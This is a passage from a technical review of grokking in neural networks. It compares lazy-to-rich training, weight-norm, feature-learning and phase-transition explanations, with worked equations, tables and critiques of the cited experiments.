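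A network that learns features can exploit this. Earlier theoretical work found that two-layer networks that receive fresh examples throughout training can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to $D$. With between roughly $D$ and $D^2$ examples, a network can therefore generalise only by learning features, and Kumar and colleagues predict grokking in this range. For a polynomial of degree $k$, the upper end of the range rises to $D^k$.

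The dependence on $D$ is firmer than the dependence on ε. With noise-free labels and $D=10$, there are only 65 linear and quadratic coefficients to find, so a wide linear model could recover them from 65 suitable examples if it trained for long enough, however small ε was. A small ε mainly increases the training time needed.

### Where the test error comes from

Because two averages describe the network, Kumar and colleagues can write its expected test loss exactly:

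$$L=\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2}{D}-\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{D}\operatorname{Tr}M\right)^2+\frac{1}{2D^2}\left\lVert\alpha\varepsilon M-\beta\beta^\top\right\rVert_F^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2 ,$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}M$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix. The leading term is an error of overall scale: it is zero when the squared weights add up to the right total. The middle term is a misalignment error, which vanishes only when the weights also point along β. The last is the cost of the useless linear part.

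In this example, $D=10$, $|\beta|^2=10$, α = 1 and ε = 0.1. At the start $M$ is the identity, so $\operatorname{Tr}M=10$ and the scale error is $(1-0.1)^2/4$, or about 0.20. The misalignment error is $98.1/200$, or about 0.49. The table compares this initial state with three others, one of which has an invented linear part with $|\bar w|^2=3$.

| State of the weights | Scale error | Misalignment error | Linear error | Test loss |
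|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Starting $M$, plus a linear part | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Correct scale, no preferred direction | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Aligned with β | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the scale alone removes only about a third of the starting loss, because most of the loss comes from weights that point in no particular direction. (In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output, so that it starts by predicting zero everywhere. The starting loss in this example would then be 0.75.)

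In a run that groks, the linear error grows first. A finite training set always contains some linear pattern that matches its labels by chance, and the initial kernel makes such patterns by far the fastest to learn. Fitting them lowers the training loss and raises the test loss. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights begin to align with β and the linear part shrinks, so the test loss falls.

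Alignment also changes the kernel. As $M$ approaches a multiple of $\beta\beta^\top$, the quadratic part of $K$ approaches a multiple of $(x\cdot x')(\beta\cdot x)(\beta\cdot x')$. Among quadratic functions, this kernel can learn only those with $\beta\cdot x$ as a factor, which form a space of dimension $D$ instead of $D(D+1)/2$. The new features therefore suit the target much better than the old ones, and the network needs far fewer examples to learn the target.

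Kumar and colleagues used the same decomposition to show why the amount of data matters. With 50 training examples, the network put a lot of weight on linear functions and never removed it, so it fitted the training set but failed on the test set. With 120 examples, the linear error rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the linear error stayed low, and the training and test losses fell together.

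### Separating laziness from alignment

Raising the output scale α makes training lazier, but it also multiplies the kernel by α², so Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α² to keep the output changing at the same initial speed. Each weight's gradient is α times as large, so with the smaller learning rate the weights move 1/α times as fast. With α = 10, the network reaches its lazy fit after moving its weights about a tenth as far as with α = 1, and its features take correspondingly longer to change.

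Raising α at a fixed ε lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss. At small α the delay disappeared, and at very large α the network stayed close to kernel regression and ended with a poor test loss. These changes were continuous, with no threshold in α at which grokking began.

Lowering ε at a fixed α also lengthened the delay. With a large ε the test loss fell almost at once. But the networks with a small ε, whose initial features suited the task worst, ended with the lowest test loss. Kumar and colleagues explain this by estimating how far a lazy network has to move to fit its labels:

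$$|w-w_0|^2\sim y^\top K^{-1}y ,$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels and $K$ is the kernel evaluated on every pair of training inputs. If the labels match an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ, the right-hand side is $|y|^2/\kappa$. Labels with a small eigenvalue therefore require a large movement, and a large movement breaks the linear approximation. A misaligned task makes the initial features fail, but it also forces the network to replace them.

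Changing ε alters the neurons as well as the alignment, which makes it an imperfect test. A more general measure of alignment is

$$\frac{y^\top K_0\,y}{\lVert K_0\rVert_F\,|y|^2},$$

where $K_0$ is the initial kernel, in practice evaluated on the test inputs. Its maximum is 1. For the example with $D=10$, averaging over all possible inputs gives about 0.002 at ε = 0.1 and 0.16 at ε = 1.

Kumar and colleagues varied this measure by replacing the labels with a chosen eigenvector of the initial kernel, while keeping the architecture and the random inputs the same. With the top eigenvector as labels, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked. With the 100th, it fitted the training data and never generalised, although more data later made such hard labels learnable. Of the toy experiments, this one isolates alignment best, because it does not change α, the activation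 or the distribution of starting weights.

In another experiment, they mixed a small part of the final solution into the starting weights of a network that would otherwise grok. Even a slight increase in alignment removed the early rise in test loss. The delay persisted after several changes to the task, including targets that depend on two or three directions and polynomials of degree three and four, so it does not depend on special properties of a quadratic target.

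### Changing the delay without changing the weights

The toy model shows that lazy training can produce grokking. To argue that it also does so elsewhere, Kumar and colleagues took tasks on which other researchers had already seen delayed generalisation and changed α while keeping the initial weight norm fixed.

On MNIST, they began with the enlarged starting weights that Liu and colleagues had used to induce grokking. Lowering α shortened the delay continuously until it disappeared at α = 0.0001. On the student–teacher task, they started from the run in which Liu and colleagues had doubled the student's weights. Lowering α removed the apparent delay, and raising it made the delay more pronounced. They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, and the delay disappeared at α = 0.15. Changing α had the same effect in a two-layer network trained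 on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, whose weight norm rose during training.

These results count against the idea that the starting norm alone determines whether a network groks, but they separate the two explanations less well than they seem to. Scaling the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms also scales its output, so an $L$-layer network with output scale α and weights $w$ computes the same function as an unscaled one with weights $\alpha^{1/L}w$. Under plain gradient descent, the two also train identically once the learning rate is adjusted. For example, reducing α by a factor of eight in a three-layer network is the same as halving its weights. Liu and colleagues could reply that the relevant norm is that of the rescaled weights, and that Kumar and colleagues did change it.

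Kumar and colleagues found this equivalence themselves but drew the opposite conclusion. In their two-layer networks, the final test loss and the relative movement of the weights depended on the starting scale $s$ and $\alpha$ mainly through the product $s^2\alpha$. They take this to mean that a large starting norm is one of several ways to make training lazy.

The transformer experiment is the best evidence that α matters separately from the norm, because the equivalence between the two is not exact for a transformer. It is not exact for a network with tanh activations either, but that network's apparent delay on the student–teacher task came from the accuracy threshold.

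*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that the effects of α can be confounded with those of hyper-parameters, the settings chosen before training, and concludes that the lazy-to-rich interpretation has limited applicability. Confounding could arise, for example, if the learning rate η changes with α, because ηλ, the rate at which AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights, would then change too. Either α or ηλ could then cause a change in the delay.

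*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the change from lazy to rich dynamics as an established theoretical characterisation of grokking, but calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear.

### Laziness as a ratio

Output scale, starting weights and target size all affect laziness, and a simpler kind of network shows why. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study layerwise linear models before turning to more complicated ones. These networks have several layers but no nonlinear activations. In the smallest example, the output is $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of two successive layers, and the target is $Sx$. With inputs of unit variance, gradient descent in very small steps gives

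$$\frac{da}{dt}=-b\,(ab-S),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-a\,(ab-S).$$

The size of each weight controls how fast the other changes. If both start small, learning is slow at first and then accelerates as each speeds up the other. A single-layer linear model has no feedback of this kind, and its error shrinks at a steady exponential rate from the start. The feedback has little effect in a two-layer network if training ends before the weights have changed much, or if one layer is so much larger than the other that only the smaller one changes. The network then trains lazily, behaving like the linear model.

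Nam and colleagues solve this exactly for a network with many hidden neurons and output $f(x)=\frac{x}{Z}\sum_i a_ib_i$, where $Z$ is a constant that shrinks the output. Let $\Sigma_0=\frac{1}{2Z}\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)$ measure the size of the starting weights. Suppose that the starting output is zero and that $a_i$ and $b_i$ start at the same size in every neuron. Some neurons then push the output towards the target and others push it away. Training multiplies the contribution of every helpful neuron by

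$$\gamma=\frac{S+\sqrt{\Sigma_0^2+S^2}}{\Sigma_0}$$

and divides that of every unhelpful one by the same factor. If $\Sigma_0$ is 100 times the target $S$, γ is 1.01, so each neuron changes by about 1% and the network still fits the target. If $\Sigma_0$ is a tenth of $S$, γ is about 20, and the helpful neurons take over.

The important quantity is therefore the ratio $\Sigma_0/S$, which Nam and colleagues call the weight-to-target ratio. Kumar and colleagues' output scale α is proportional to $1/Z$, so raising α raises the ratio, as does enlarging the weights or shrinking the targets.

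This model explains lazy training better than grokking. It assumes unlimited training data and has only one input, so every trained network computes the same function, $Sx$, and there can be no gap between training and test loss. To study generalisation, Nam and colleagues trained a four-layer tanh network on 1,000 MNIST images, with starting weights five times the usual size, and it grokked. Enlarging the targets, shrinking the inputs, shrinking the starting weights and shrinking the output each removed the delay.

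Enlarging the targets changes neither the network nor its weights, so the starting norm alone cannot explain that result. The result still fits a version of the account by Liu and colleagues, because larger targets require larger outputs and so raise the range of good norms. Nam and colleagues cite a finding by Kunin and colleagues (2024) that is harder to express in terms of a single norm. Shrinking the starting values of a transformer's token embeddings, the vectors that encode its input symbols, substantially shortened the time it took to grok. The embeddings made up less than 6% of the transformer's weights, so how the starting scale is divided between layers seems to matter as well as its total.

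But rich training does not guarantee good features. Nam and colleagues point out that an image classifier trained on random labels can still develop last-layer features that cluster by class, even though it has nothing general to learn. In Lyu and colleagues' "misgrokking" example, leaving the lazy regime lowered test accuracy. A change in the features explains late generalisation only if the new features suit the task better than the old ones.

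### A transformer that left the lazy regime early

Kumar and colleagues compared several networks with their linear approximations during training. On the student–teacher task, the approximation followed the real network until the loss had halved. The transformer trained on modular addition diverged from its approximation almost immediately, which they attribute to weight decay, but it still grokked.

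This fits poorly with an account in which the network memorises in the lazy regime and generalises after leaving it, because the transformer spent most of its delay outside that regime, at least as defined by the linear approximation at the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues accept this and call the change from lazy to rich training a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism for delayed feature learning. They still count the effect of α on the transformer as support for their view. That support is weaker than in the toy model, because α could be slowing a later stage of feature learning instead of prolonging an initial lazy stage.

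They also do not predict how many examples a network needs to grok, or how long the delay will last. The range between $D$ and $D^2$ examples is a scaling estimate, and the α and ε experiments show the direction of each effect but give no formula for its size.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) claims to give the first quantitative theory connecting lazy-to-rich training with delayed generalisation. It covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights, trained with squared error and weight decay (a penalty on the squared norm of the weights). In the theory, the small errors that remain after the network fits its training data continue to strengthen the part of the kernel that suits the task, while weight decay opposes this growth. The resulting timescale is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, so the theory does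 not apply to the runs of Kumar and colleagues that grokked without weight decay.

### Features that improve before test accuracy does

If a network can grok after leaving the lazy regime, its features may already be improving while its test accuracy is flat. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026) looked for this by dividing each network into an encoder (everything up to the last hidden layer) and a read-out (the final linear layer, which turns features into answers).

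They measured the quality of the encoder's features by their critical dimension. This is the smallest number of randomly chosen directions onto which the features can be projected so that a linear boundary separates the classes at least half the time. A low critical dimension means that the classes are easy to separate. On a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, the critical dimension should stay near its starting value throughout the delay and drop when test accuracy begins to rise.

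Chou and colleagues trained ordinary multilayer networks and transformers on three tasks: addition modulo 113, combining reorderings of five objects, and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the answer depends on only three of 40 binary inputs, and the network has to learn which three. In all six combinations of task and architecture, the critical dimension started to fall well before test accuracy rose. By the time accuracy rose, the critical dimension had completed between about 20% and 80% of its total fall on the training data, and between 5% and 50% on the test data. The evidence from the parity transformer is weaker because it clearly grokked in only one of three runs.

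Chou and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between last-layer features matched the similarities between labels. This match indicates how quickly a linear read-out could learn from those features. It was much closer on training data than on test data. In the example they describe most fully, the gap was largest at about the time the network finished fitting its training set, and closed as the network generalised. They conclude that features improve slowly throughout training while the read-out adapts quickly to the training examples.

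The comparison runs are less well controlled. Networks that did not grok had a smaller gap between training and test data, which Chou and colleagues take as confirmation that the gap is specific to grokking. But most of those networks also had more training data, which alone should narrow the gap. For the reordering task, the multilayer network trained on 42% of the table when it grokked and 75% when it did not. The transformer on modular addition had the same amount of data in both cases, but its comparison run started with a smaller final layer and used an effective learning rate about seven times as high.

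Chou and colleagues present their findings as contrary to the lazy-to-rich account. The results rule out a version in which features stay fixed until test accuracy changes, but Kumar and colleagues had not quite claimed that. In Kumar and colleagues' run on modular addition, test loss was changing while test accuracy stayed near zero, and the speed of feature learning varied gradually with α. Most of the networks that Chou and colleagues studied were also trained using AdamW with weight decay, and Kumar and colleagues had already seen a transformer leave the lazy regime early under those conditions. Both groups' evidence fits the weaker claim that grokking occurs when a network fits its training data much faster than it learns features that generalise.

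The results on MNIST are a more direct problem for Kumar and colleagues' explanation. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 images and starting weights six times the usual size. At regular points during training, they froze the encoder and trained a new linear classifier on its features. The accuracy of this classifier fell during the delay while the critical dimension rose, so the features were getting worse. Neither change occurred with standard starting weights and 10,000 images, but Chou and colleagues changed both settings together, so it is unclear which was responsible.

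Chou and colleagues call this case spurious grokking and attribute the delay to a badly adjusted read-out on top of deteriorating features. If they are right, Kumar and colleagues' MNIST experiment shows that α controls the length of the delay, but not that the network was slowly learning better features during it.

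## A first-order phase transition in the trained network

Liu et al. and Kumar et al. both follow a network's weights from their starting values. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) instead study the network after so much training that its starting weights no longer matter. In *Droplets of Good Representations*, the preprint of their phase-transition paper, they argue that grokking results from an abrupt change in this final state.

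### Training with noise until equilibrium

Rubin and colleagues train their networks with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and a small random push to every weight at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w-\eta\nabla L(w)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi .$$

Here ξ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, and $T$ sets the strength of the noise. The weights never stop moving, but after enough steps the probability of finding them in any particular arrangement stops changing. The network is then in equilibrium.

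Without data, each step multiplies a weight's variance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ and adds $2\eta T$. At equilibrium the two effects cancel, so for small $\eta$ the variance is $T/\lambda$. The network has $d$ inputs and $N$ hidden neurons. Rubin and colleagues choose each layer's weight decay so that, without data, each incoming weight of a hidden neuron has variance $\sigma_w^2/d$ and each outgoing weight has variance $\sigma_a^2/N$.

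With $n$ training examples, the equilibrium distribution is

$$p(w)\propto p_0(w)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution without data, and the noise level σ² equals $T/2$ if the loss $L$ is the sum of the squared errors. Weights that fit the data well are more likely, and the fit counts for more when σ² is small or there are many examples. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, show that this is also the distribution that Bayesian inference would give for the weights after seeing the data. The starting weights do not appear in the formula, so the starting norm, which is central to the account of Liu and colleagues, has no effect on the equilibrium.

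### What a neuron gains by specialising

The main task has a teacher whose answer depends on a single direction $w^*$ of length 1:

$$y(x)=z+\varepsilon\,(z^3-3z),\qquad z=w^*\!\cdot x .$$

The entries of $x$ are independent standard normal variables, so the cubic part $z^3-3z$ is uncorrelated with the linear part $z$. The student is a two-layer network $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\operatorname{erf}(w_i\cdot x)$, and training changes both layers.

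The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi=w\cdot w^*$ between a neuron's incoming weights and the teacher's direction. Without data, Φ is typically about ±0.06 at the settings Rubin and colleagues used. A specialised neuron has an overlap of about 1.

To find the distribution of Φ, they make a mean-field approximation, replacing the influence of all the other neurons on a given neuron by its average. The neuron then responds only to the remaining error, $r(x)=y(x)-\bar f(x)$, where $\bar f$ is the average output of the trained networks. How well the neuron's output matches this error is measured by

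$$A(w)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} r(x_\mu)\operatorname{erf}(w\cdot x_\mu).$$

The fit multiplies the probability of a neuron with outgoing weight $a$ by $e^{aA}$, and weight decay multiplies it by $e^{-Na^2/2\sigma_a^2}$. Averaging over $a$ leaves a factor proportional to $e^{\sigma_a^2A^2/2N}$. Matching the error with either sign raises the neuron's probability, because the outgoing weight can be positive or negative.

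The decay of the incoming weights works against this gain. Together they give the action $S$, which is the negative logarithm of the neuron's probability, up to a constant:

$$S(w)=\frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N}A(w)^2 .$$

The lower the action, the more likely the weights.

With many examples, the sum in $A$ approaches an average over all possible inputs. Rubin and colleagues calculate that average exactly. Write the remaining error as $r=b\,z+c\,(z^3-3z)$, so that $b$ is the linear part still to be learned and $c$ the cubic part. Then, apart from a constant,

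$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{d}=\frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2}-\frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b-\frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^2,\qquad D=1+2\sigma_w^2+2\Phi^2,$$

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4dN}.$$

The effective interaction $u$ sets the strength of the gain from matching the error relative to the penalty on larger weights. It scales with the square of the number of examples because $A$ is a sum over examples and the gain depends on $A^2$. Doubling the data therefore multiplies $u$ by four. Halving σ² also multiplies $u$ by four, and halving the width doubles it. In a very wide network with the other quantities fixed, $u$ approaches zero and no neuron specialises, which is the fixed-feature limit seen in lazy training.

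The experiments used $\sigma_w^2=0.5$, which simplifies the action to

$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{d}=\Phi^2-\frac{u}{\pi}\,s\,(b-cs)^2,\qquad s=\frac{\Phi^2}{1+\Phi^2}.$$

Rubin and colleagues set ε = −0.3, so $c=-0.3$ until the network starts to learn the cubic part. The term $-cs$ is then positive, and the bracket grows as the neuron aligns with the teacher. An aligned neuron reduces both the linear and the cubic error because erf flattens at both ends, as the teacher's curve begins to do. With ε = +0.3, the contributions of the two errors to the bracket would partly cancel, and the formula would require a much larger $u$ before any neuron specialised. The match between the activation and the target therefore helps produce the transition in this example.

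The table shows $S/d$ at three noise levels for $n=3{,}000$, $d=150$, $N=700$ and $\sigma_a^2=8/N$, assuming that no neuron has specialised yet. Solving the theory's equations for large networks gives a linear error $b$ of about 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26 in the three columns.

| Overlap Φ | σ² = 0.20 | σ² = 0.18 | σ² = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.009 | −0.003 |
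| 0.7 | 0.029 | 0.002 | −0.032 |
| 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.052 | −0.036 |

At σ² = 0.20, the action rises steadily as Φ increases from zero, so only unaligned neurons are stable. At σ² = 0.18, the action has a second minimum near Φ = 0.7, almost level with the first and separated from it by a low barrier. At σ² = 0.16, the second minimum is well below the first. The action is the same at Φ and −Φ because erf is odd and the outgoing weight can change sign, so specialised neurons can point along the teacher's direction or against it.

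### Why only some neurons specialise

The error that drives neurons to specialise shrinks as more of them do so. Nearly every neuron therefore does not specialise as soon as the noise falls a little below the threshold, although the last column alone would imply this.

In the theory, the average output is a kernel regression whose kernel comes from the trained neurons instead of the random starting ones. Setting aside the coupling between the linear and cubic parts, the share of each component that remains unlearned is

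$$\frac{\sigma^2/n}{\kappa+\sigma^2/n},$$

where κ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. This eigenvalue is $\sigma_a^2$ times the average, over all neurons, of the squared match between the neuron's output and the component. At σ² = 0.18, a neuron with Φ = 0.7 contributes about 17 times as much to the linear eigenvalue as a typical unspecialised neuron, so even a few of them reduce the error noticeably.

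Suppose one neuron in ten moved to Φ = 0.7 at this noise level. Solving the equations again with the coupling included gives a linear error of about 0.12 instead of 0.29. The value of $S/d$ at Φ = 0.7 rises from 0.002 to about 0.35, and with $d=150$ this makes the specialised state less likely by a factor of about $e^{53}$. Almost all of these neurons would lose their alignment. As they did, the error and the gain from specialising would grow again.

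At equilibrium, therefore, just enough neurons specialise to keep the two states about equally favourable. This is the mixed phase, and the specialised neurons are its droplets. If the noise falls further, $u$ rises, and more neurons have to specialise to bring the error down to the level at which the two states balance. The share of specialised neurons therefore grows gradually across the mixed phase.

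The mixed phase lies between two others. In one, Φ has a single bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Rubin and colleagues call this phase Gaussian feature learning, because the distribution can widen along the teacher's direction while keeping its shape. Just above the threshold in this example, the variance of Φ is already about six times its value without data. In the other phase, the specialised states dominate and the unspecialised one becomes very unlikely.

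### The predicted threshold and the measured one

For the experimental settings, a noise level of σ² = 0.18 gives

$$u=\frac{3000^2\times(8/700)}{0.18^2\times150\times700}\approx30.2,$$

which is the critical value that Rubin and colleagues predict. It is not a universal constant. It depends on the teacher, on $\sigma_w^2$ and on how much of the linear part the network has already learned.

To test the prediction, they trained 200 networks at each of several noise levels and network sizes, each for 360,000 passes through the data. The networks at each setting shared 50 random training sets but had different starting weights. At the standard size of 700 neurons, 200 networks give 140,000 values of Φ, enough to estimate the probability of rare values. The networks began to learn the cubic part at around σ² = 0.18. Above that level, the measured distribution of Φ agreed well with the theory,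 and below it the predicted second group of neurons appeared.

Rubin and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, from one-eighth of the standard width to twice it, and changed the other settings along with the width to keep $u$ the same. Cubic learning began more sharply in larger networks. The theory predicts this because the action $S$ is proportional to $d$, so a hump of fixed height in $S/d$ makes intermediate neurons rarer as $d$ grows. At $d=150$, the hump in the table adds only about 1.4 to $S$, which makes neurons at the top of it about a quarter as likely as unaligned ones. The change sharpened with size, as a first-order transition should, but even the largest networks, with about 210 inputs, were too small to show a true jump.

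The experiment also tests the predicted threshold of 30.2 only loosely. The noise levels were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so the measurements place the transition between 0.15 and 0.20, or between $u\approx44$ and $u\approx24$. The prediction falls within this range, but so would a threshold of 28 or 38. Below the transition the theory is no longer quantitatively accurate, because it ignores components of higher degree than the cubic, which start to matter once the network has learned the teacher's direction.

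Another common sign of a first-order transition is hysteresis, in which the transition point depends on the direction of change. Water, for example, can freeze at a lower temperature than the one at which ice melts. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, credit Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but the original paper contains no such test. A test would have required slowly lowering the noise in a trained network, then raising it again to see whether the transition occurred at a different level. Rubin and colleagues trained their networks separately at each noise level and aimed to reach equilibrium, where a network's history makes no difference. Hong and Hong also write that the jump occurs as regularisation or training time increases, whereas Rubin and colleagues produced it by varying noise, data or width.

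*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that whether networks show a transition is a different question from whether that transition is first-order. As evidence that it is first-order, Rubin and colleagues report that a separate group of specialised neurons appears and that the transition sharpens in larger networks.

### A cubic rule from 3,000 examples

The transition lets the network learn from far fewer examples. A very wide network with fixed features does not favour any cubic function of its inputs over another. With 150 inputs there are more than 500,000 independent cubic functions, so Rubin and colleagues estimate that such a network would need about 500,000 examples to learn the teacher's cubic part. Their finite networks started to learn it with 3,000 examples. This is within the range of dataset sizes where Kumar and colleagues expect a network to generalise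 only if it learns features.

Rubin and colleagues attribute the saving to "assisted learning". The linear part of the target is easy to learn, and the neurons align with the teacher's direction as they learn it. They can then use the same alignment for the cubic part. According to the action, if the linear error $b$ were zero while the cubic error stayed at −0.3, the specialised state would not become as favourable as the unspecialised one until $u$ reached about 236, nearly eight times the actual threshold. A target with no easy component would therefore be much harder for these networks to learn.

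The 500,000 figure is a scaling estimate, not a training result, and 3,000 examples are enough for the network to start learning the cubic part but not to master it. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to $d$, but their theory depends on $n/\sigma^2$, and they have not proved that $n$ itself can stay that small.

Göring and colleagues found a similar division between neurons on a different task. They trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons with the same kind of noise on sparse parity, where the answer depended on four of 35 inputs. The networks learned nothing about the target until the number of training examples reached a critical value, at which point their match with it rose abruptly. In the network they display, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target after the rise, and the rest stayed close to their initial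 state.

Göring and colleagues built their basic mean-field theory on the work of Rubin and colleagues. It predicted roughly when learning would begin but greatly underestimated how much the test error would then fall. They attribute the underestimate to the theory's averaging over neurons. In a real network, a neuron that starts slightly better aligned receives larger updates and aligns further. As it improves the output, it reduces the error that drives the other neurons, and weight decay comes to dominate their updates. The theory closely matched the trained networks once they let it relax the weight penalty on the inputs that mattered.

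This supports the idea that a small group of specialised neurons can implement the solution. It is weaker support for a first-order transition, because in the theory learning starts when the unspecialised state becomes unstable. In a first-order transition, the unspecialised state is still stable when the specialised state becomes equally favourable.

### Modular addition

Rubin and colleagues also apply the theory to addition modulo a prime $P$, using a two-layer network. Each neuron has one weight for each possible value of the first number and one for each possible value of the second. It adds the two weights for the numbers it receives and squares the sum.

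A neuron solves part of this task when its weights rise and fall as a wave across the numbers from 0 to $P-1$. If both sets of weights follow waves of the same frequency, squaring their sum produces a product of the two waves. That product contains a wave in the sum of the two numbers, which is the quantity the answer depends on. For each frequency $k$, let Φ be the squared strength of the wave in the first set of weights and Ψ its squared strength in the second. The symmetries of modular addition allow each frequency to be treated separately, with the action

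$$\frac{S_k}{P}=\frac{\Phi+\Psi}{2}-g\rho^2\,\Phi\Psi+\frac{\gamma}{6}\left(\Phi^3+\Psi^3\right),\qquad g=\frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4}.$$

Here ρ is the share of the target that the network has not yet learned, and $g$ corresponds to $u$ in the teacher–student task. The last term is an extra weight penalty of strength γ.

At the low points the two waves are equally strong, so Ψ can be replaced by Φ:

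$$\frac{S_k}{P}=\Phi-g\rho^2\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3 .$$

For small Φ the first term is always the largest, however big $g$ becomes, so the unspecialised state at Φ = 0 never becomes unstable. Specialisation therefore has to begin with a second minimum some distance from Φ = 0, which makes the transition first-order in this model.

Without the extra penalty, the negative term would dominate at large Φ and the action would fall without limit, so the theory would have no equilibrium. Ordinary weight decay supplies only the first term. Rubin and colleagues chose the form of the penalty so that they could still solve for each frequency separately. They report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty on the weights themselves, but those results depend on a further approximation. The existence of two phases in this model may therefore be more reliable than the exact noise levels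 at which they meet.

With $P=401$ and $N=1{,}000$, the mixed phase starts at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at σ² ≈ 0.175 when the equations are solved numerically. The remaining error falls by about 30% over this range. It falls gradually for the same reason as in the teacher–student task. To keep the two states level, $g\rho^2$ has to stay almost constant, and since $g$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, the error ρ has to shrink roughly in proportion to σ².

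Even a 30% fall could produce a jump in accuracy like the one Power and colleagues observed, from guessing to near-perfect, because in this theory the average output is always the target multiplied by $1-\rho$. When ρ = 0.7, the output for every sum is 0.3 times the correct pattern, and its largest entry is already in the right place. The averaged network's accuracy would therefore rise from chance to 100% as soon as ρ dropped below 1. The abruptness would again depend on the measure, although here there is also a sharp change inside the network.

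The wave-like states agree with the cosine weights in Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), from which Rubin and colleagues took the network and the task. Rubin and colleagues got their figures for modular addition by solving equations, not by training networks. Their theory also uses all $P^2$ sums as training data, which leaves none for testing, although they call ρ a measure of test error.

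### From equilibrium to a delay in training

The same difficulty affects the teacher–student theory. Its main approximation takes the number of examples to infinity while holding $n/\sigma^2$ fixed, which replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all inputs. Training and test error then become the same quantity, so a network in this limit cannot memorise its training set without also generalising. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation hides delayed generalisation.

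The theory also does not include time, whereas grokking happens within a single run at a fixed noise level, data size and width. A first-order transition suggests one possible connection: a network could remain in the unspecialised state long after the specialised one had become more favourable, much as supercooled water stays liquid, until noise carried some neurons over the barrier between them. Rubin and colleagues do not calculate how long that would take. Göring and colleagues also leave open how their equilibrium theory relates to the course of training.

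In an appendix, Rubin and colleagues looked for the missing delay by training 50 networks at each of three widths (2,800, 1,400 and 700 neurons). Each network trained on only 600 examples for 7 million passes through the data, with $d=150$, a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2) and a noise level of σ² = 0.05. Narrowing the network raises $u$ without changing the data or the noise. They varied width rather than noise here because very small noise would bring back the limit in which training and test error coincide, and large noise would prevent the network from learning even its training data.

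The distribution of Φ changed with width as the theory predicts. At a width of 2,800 it had a single group of neurons around zero. At 1,400 there were two more groups, and at 700 these were larger. For these settings, the theory's equations give a transition at a width of about 2,500, between the two widest networks, although 600 examples are far from the theory's limit.

The networks with 700 neurons also showed a delay over training time. Their test loss stayed level or rose slightly for a long time, then dropped sharply. The drop is in the loss itself, not only in accuracy. The narrower networks kept improving on the cubic part on test data after their progress on training data had slowed. This delay is Rubin and colleagues' best evidence for connecting their transition to grokking, because the specialised neurons and the late improvement occurred in the same networks.

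The experiment does not establish that specialisation causes the late improvement. Rubin and colleagues compare the distribution of Φ between widths and follow the losses over time, but they do not report how the distribution changed during a run. If specialisation does cause the improvement, the second group of neurons should appear as the test loss begins to drop. The group could instead form earlier and grow slowly, which would be closer to the gradual improvement in features that Chou and colleagues measured.

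Widening a network changes its equilibrium but also makes its training lazier, so Kumar and colleagues would also expect the widest networks to be the slowest to learn the teacher's direction. Their account and that of Rubin and colleagues therefore predict the same thing about which width should learn the cubic part. To distinguish them, an experiment would have to change how lazy the training is at the start without changing the equilibrium, for example by changing only the starting weights. The theory of Rubin and colleagues predicts that the final share of specialised neurons would stay the same, even if the delay changed.

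## Whether the weight norm has to fall

In the account by Liu and colleagues, the delay ends when the weight norm has fallen far enough. That account can involve four different claims:

- A falling norm accompanies grokking.
- A falling norm is necessary, so a network whose norm stays constant or rises cannot grok.
- A low norm is sufficient, so a network that has fitted its training data will generalise once its norm is low enough.
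- The norm sets the timing, with a larger norm giving a longer delay.

Experiments to date have refuted the claims that a falling weight norm is necessary for grokking and that it is sufficient, since a single counterexample is enough to refute either one. The norm does fall during grokking in many networks trained with weight decay, and this can be a common pattern even if it has exceptions. To test whether the norm affects when grokking happens, researchers have to control the norm, because a correlation alone would not settle the question. The norm does affect the timing in some networks, possibly because it changes the size of their outputs.

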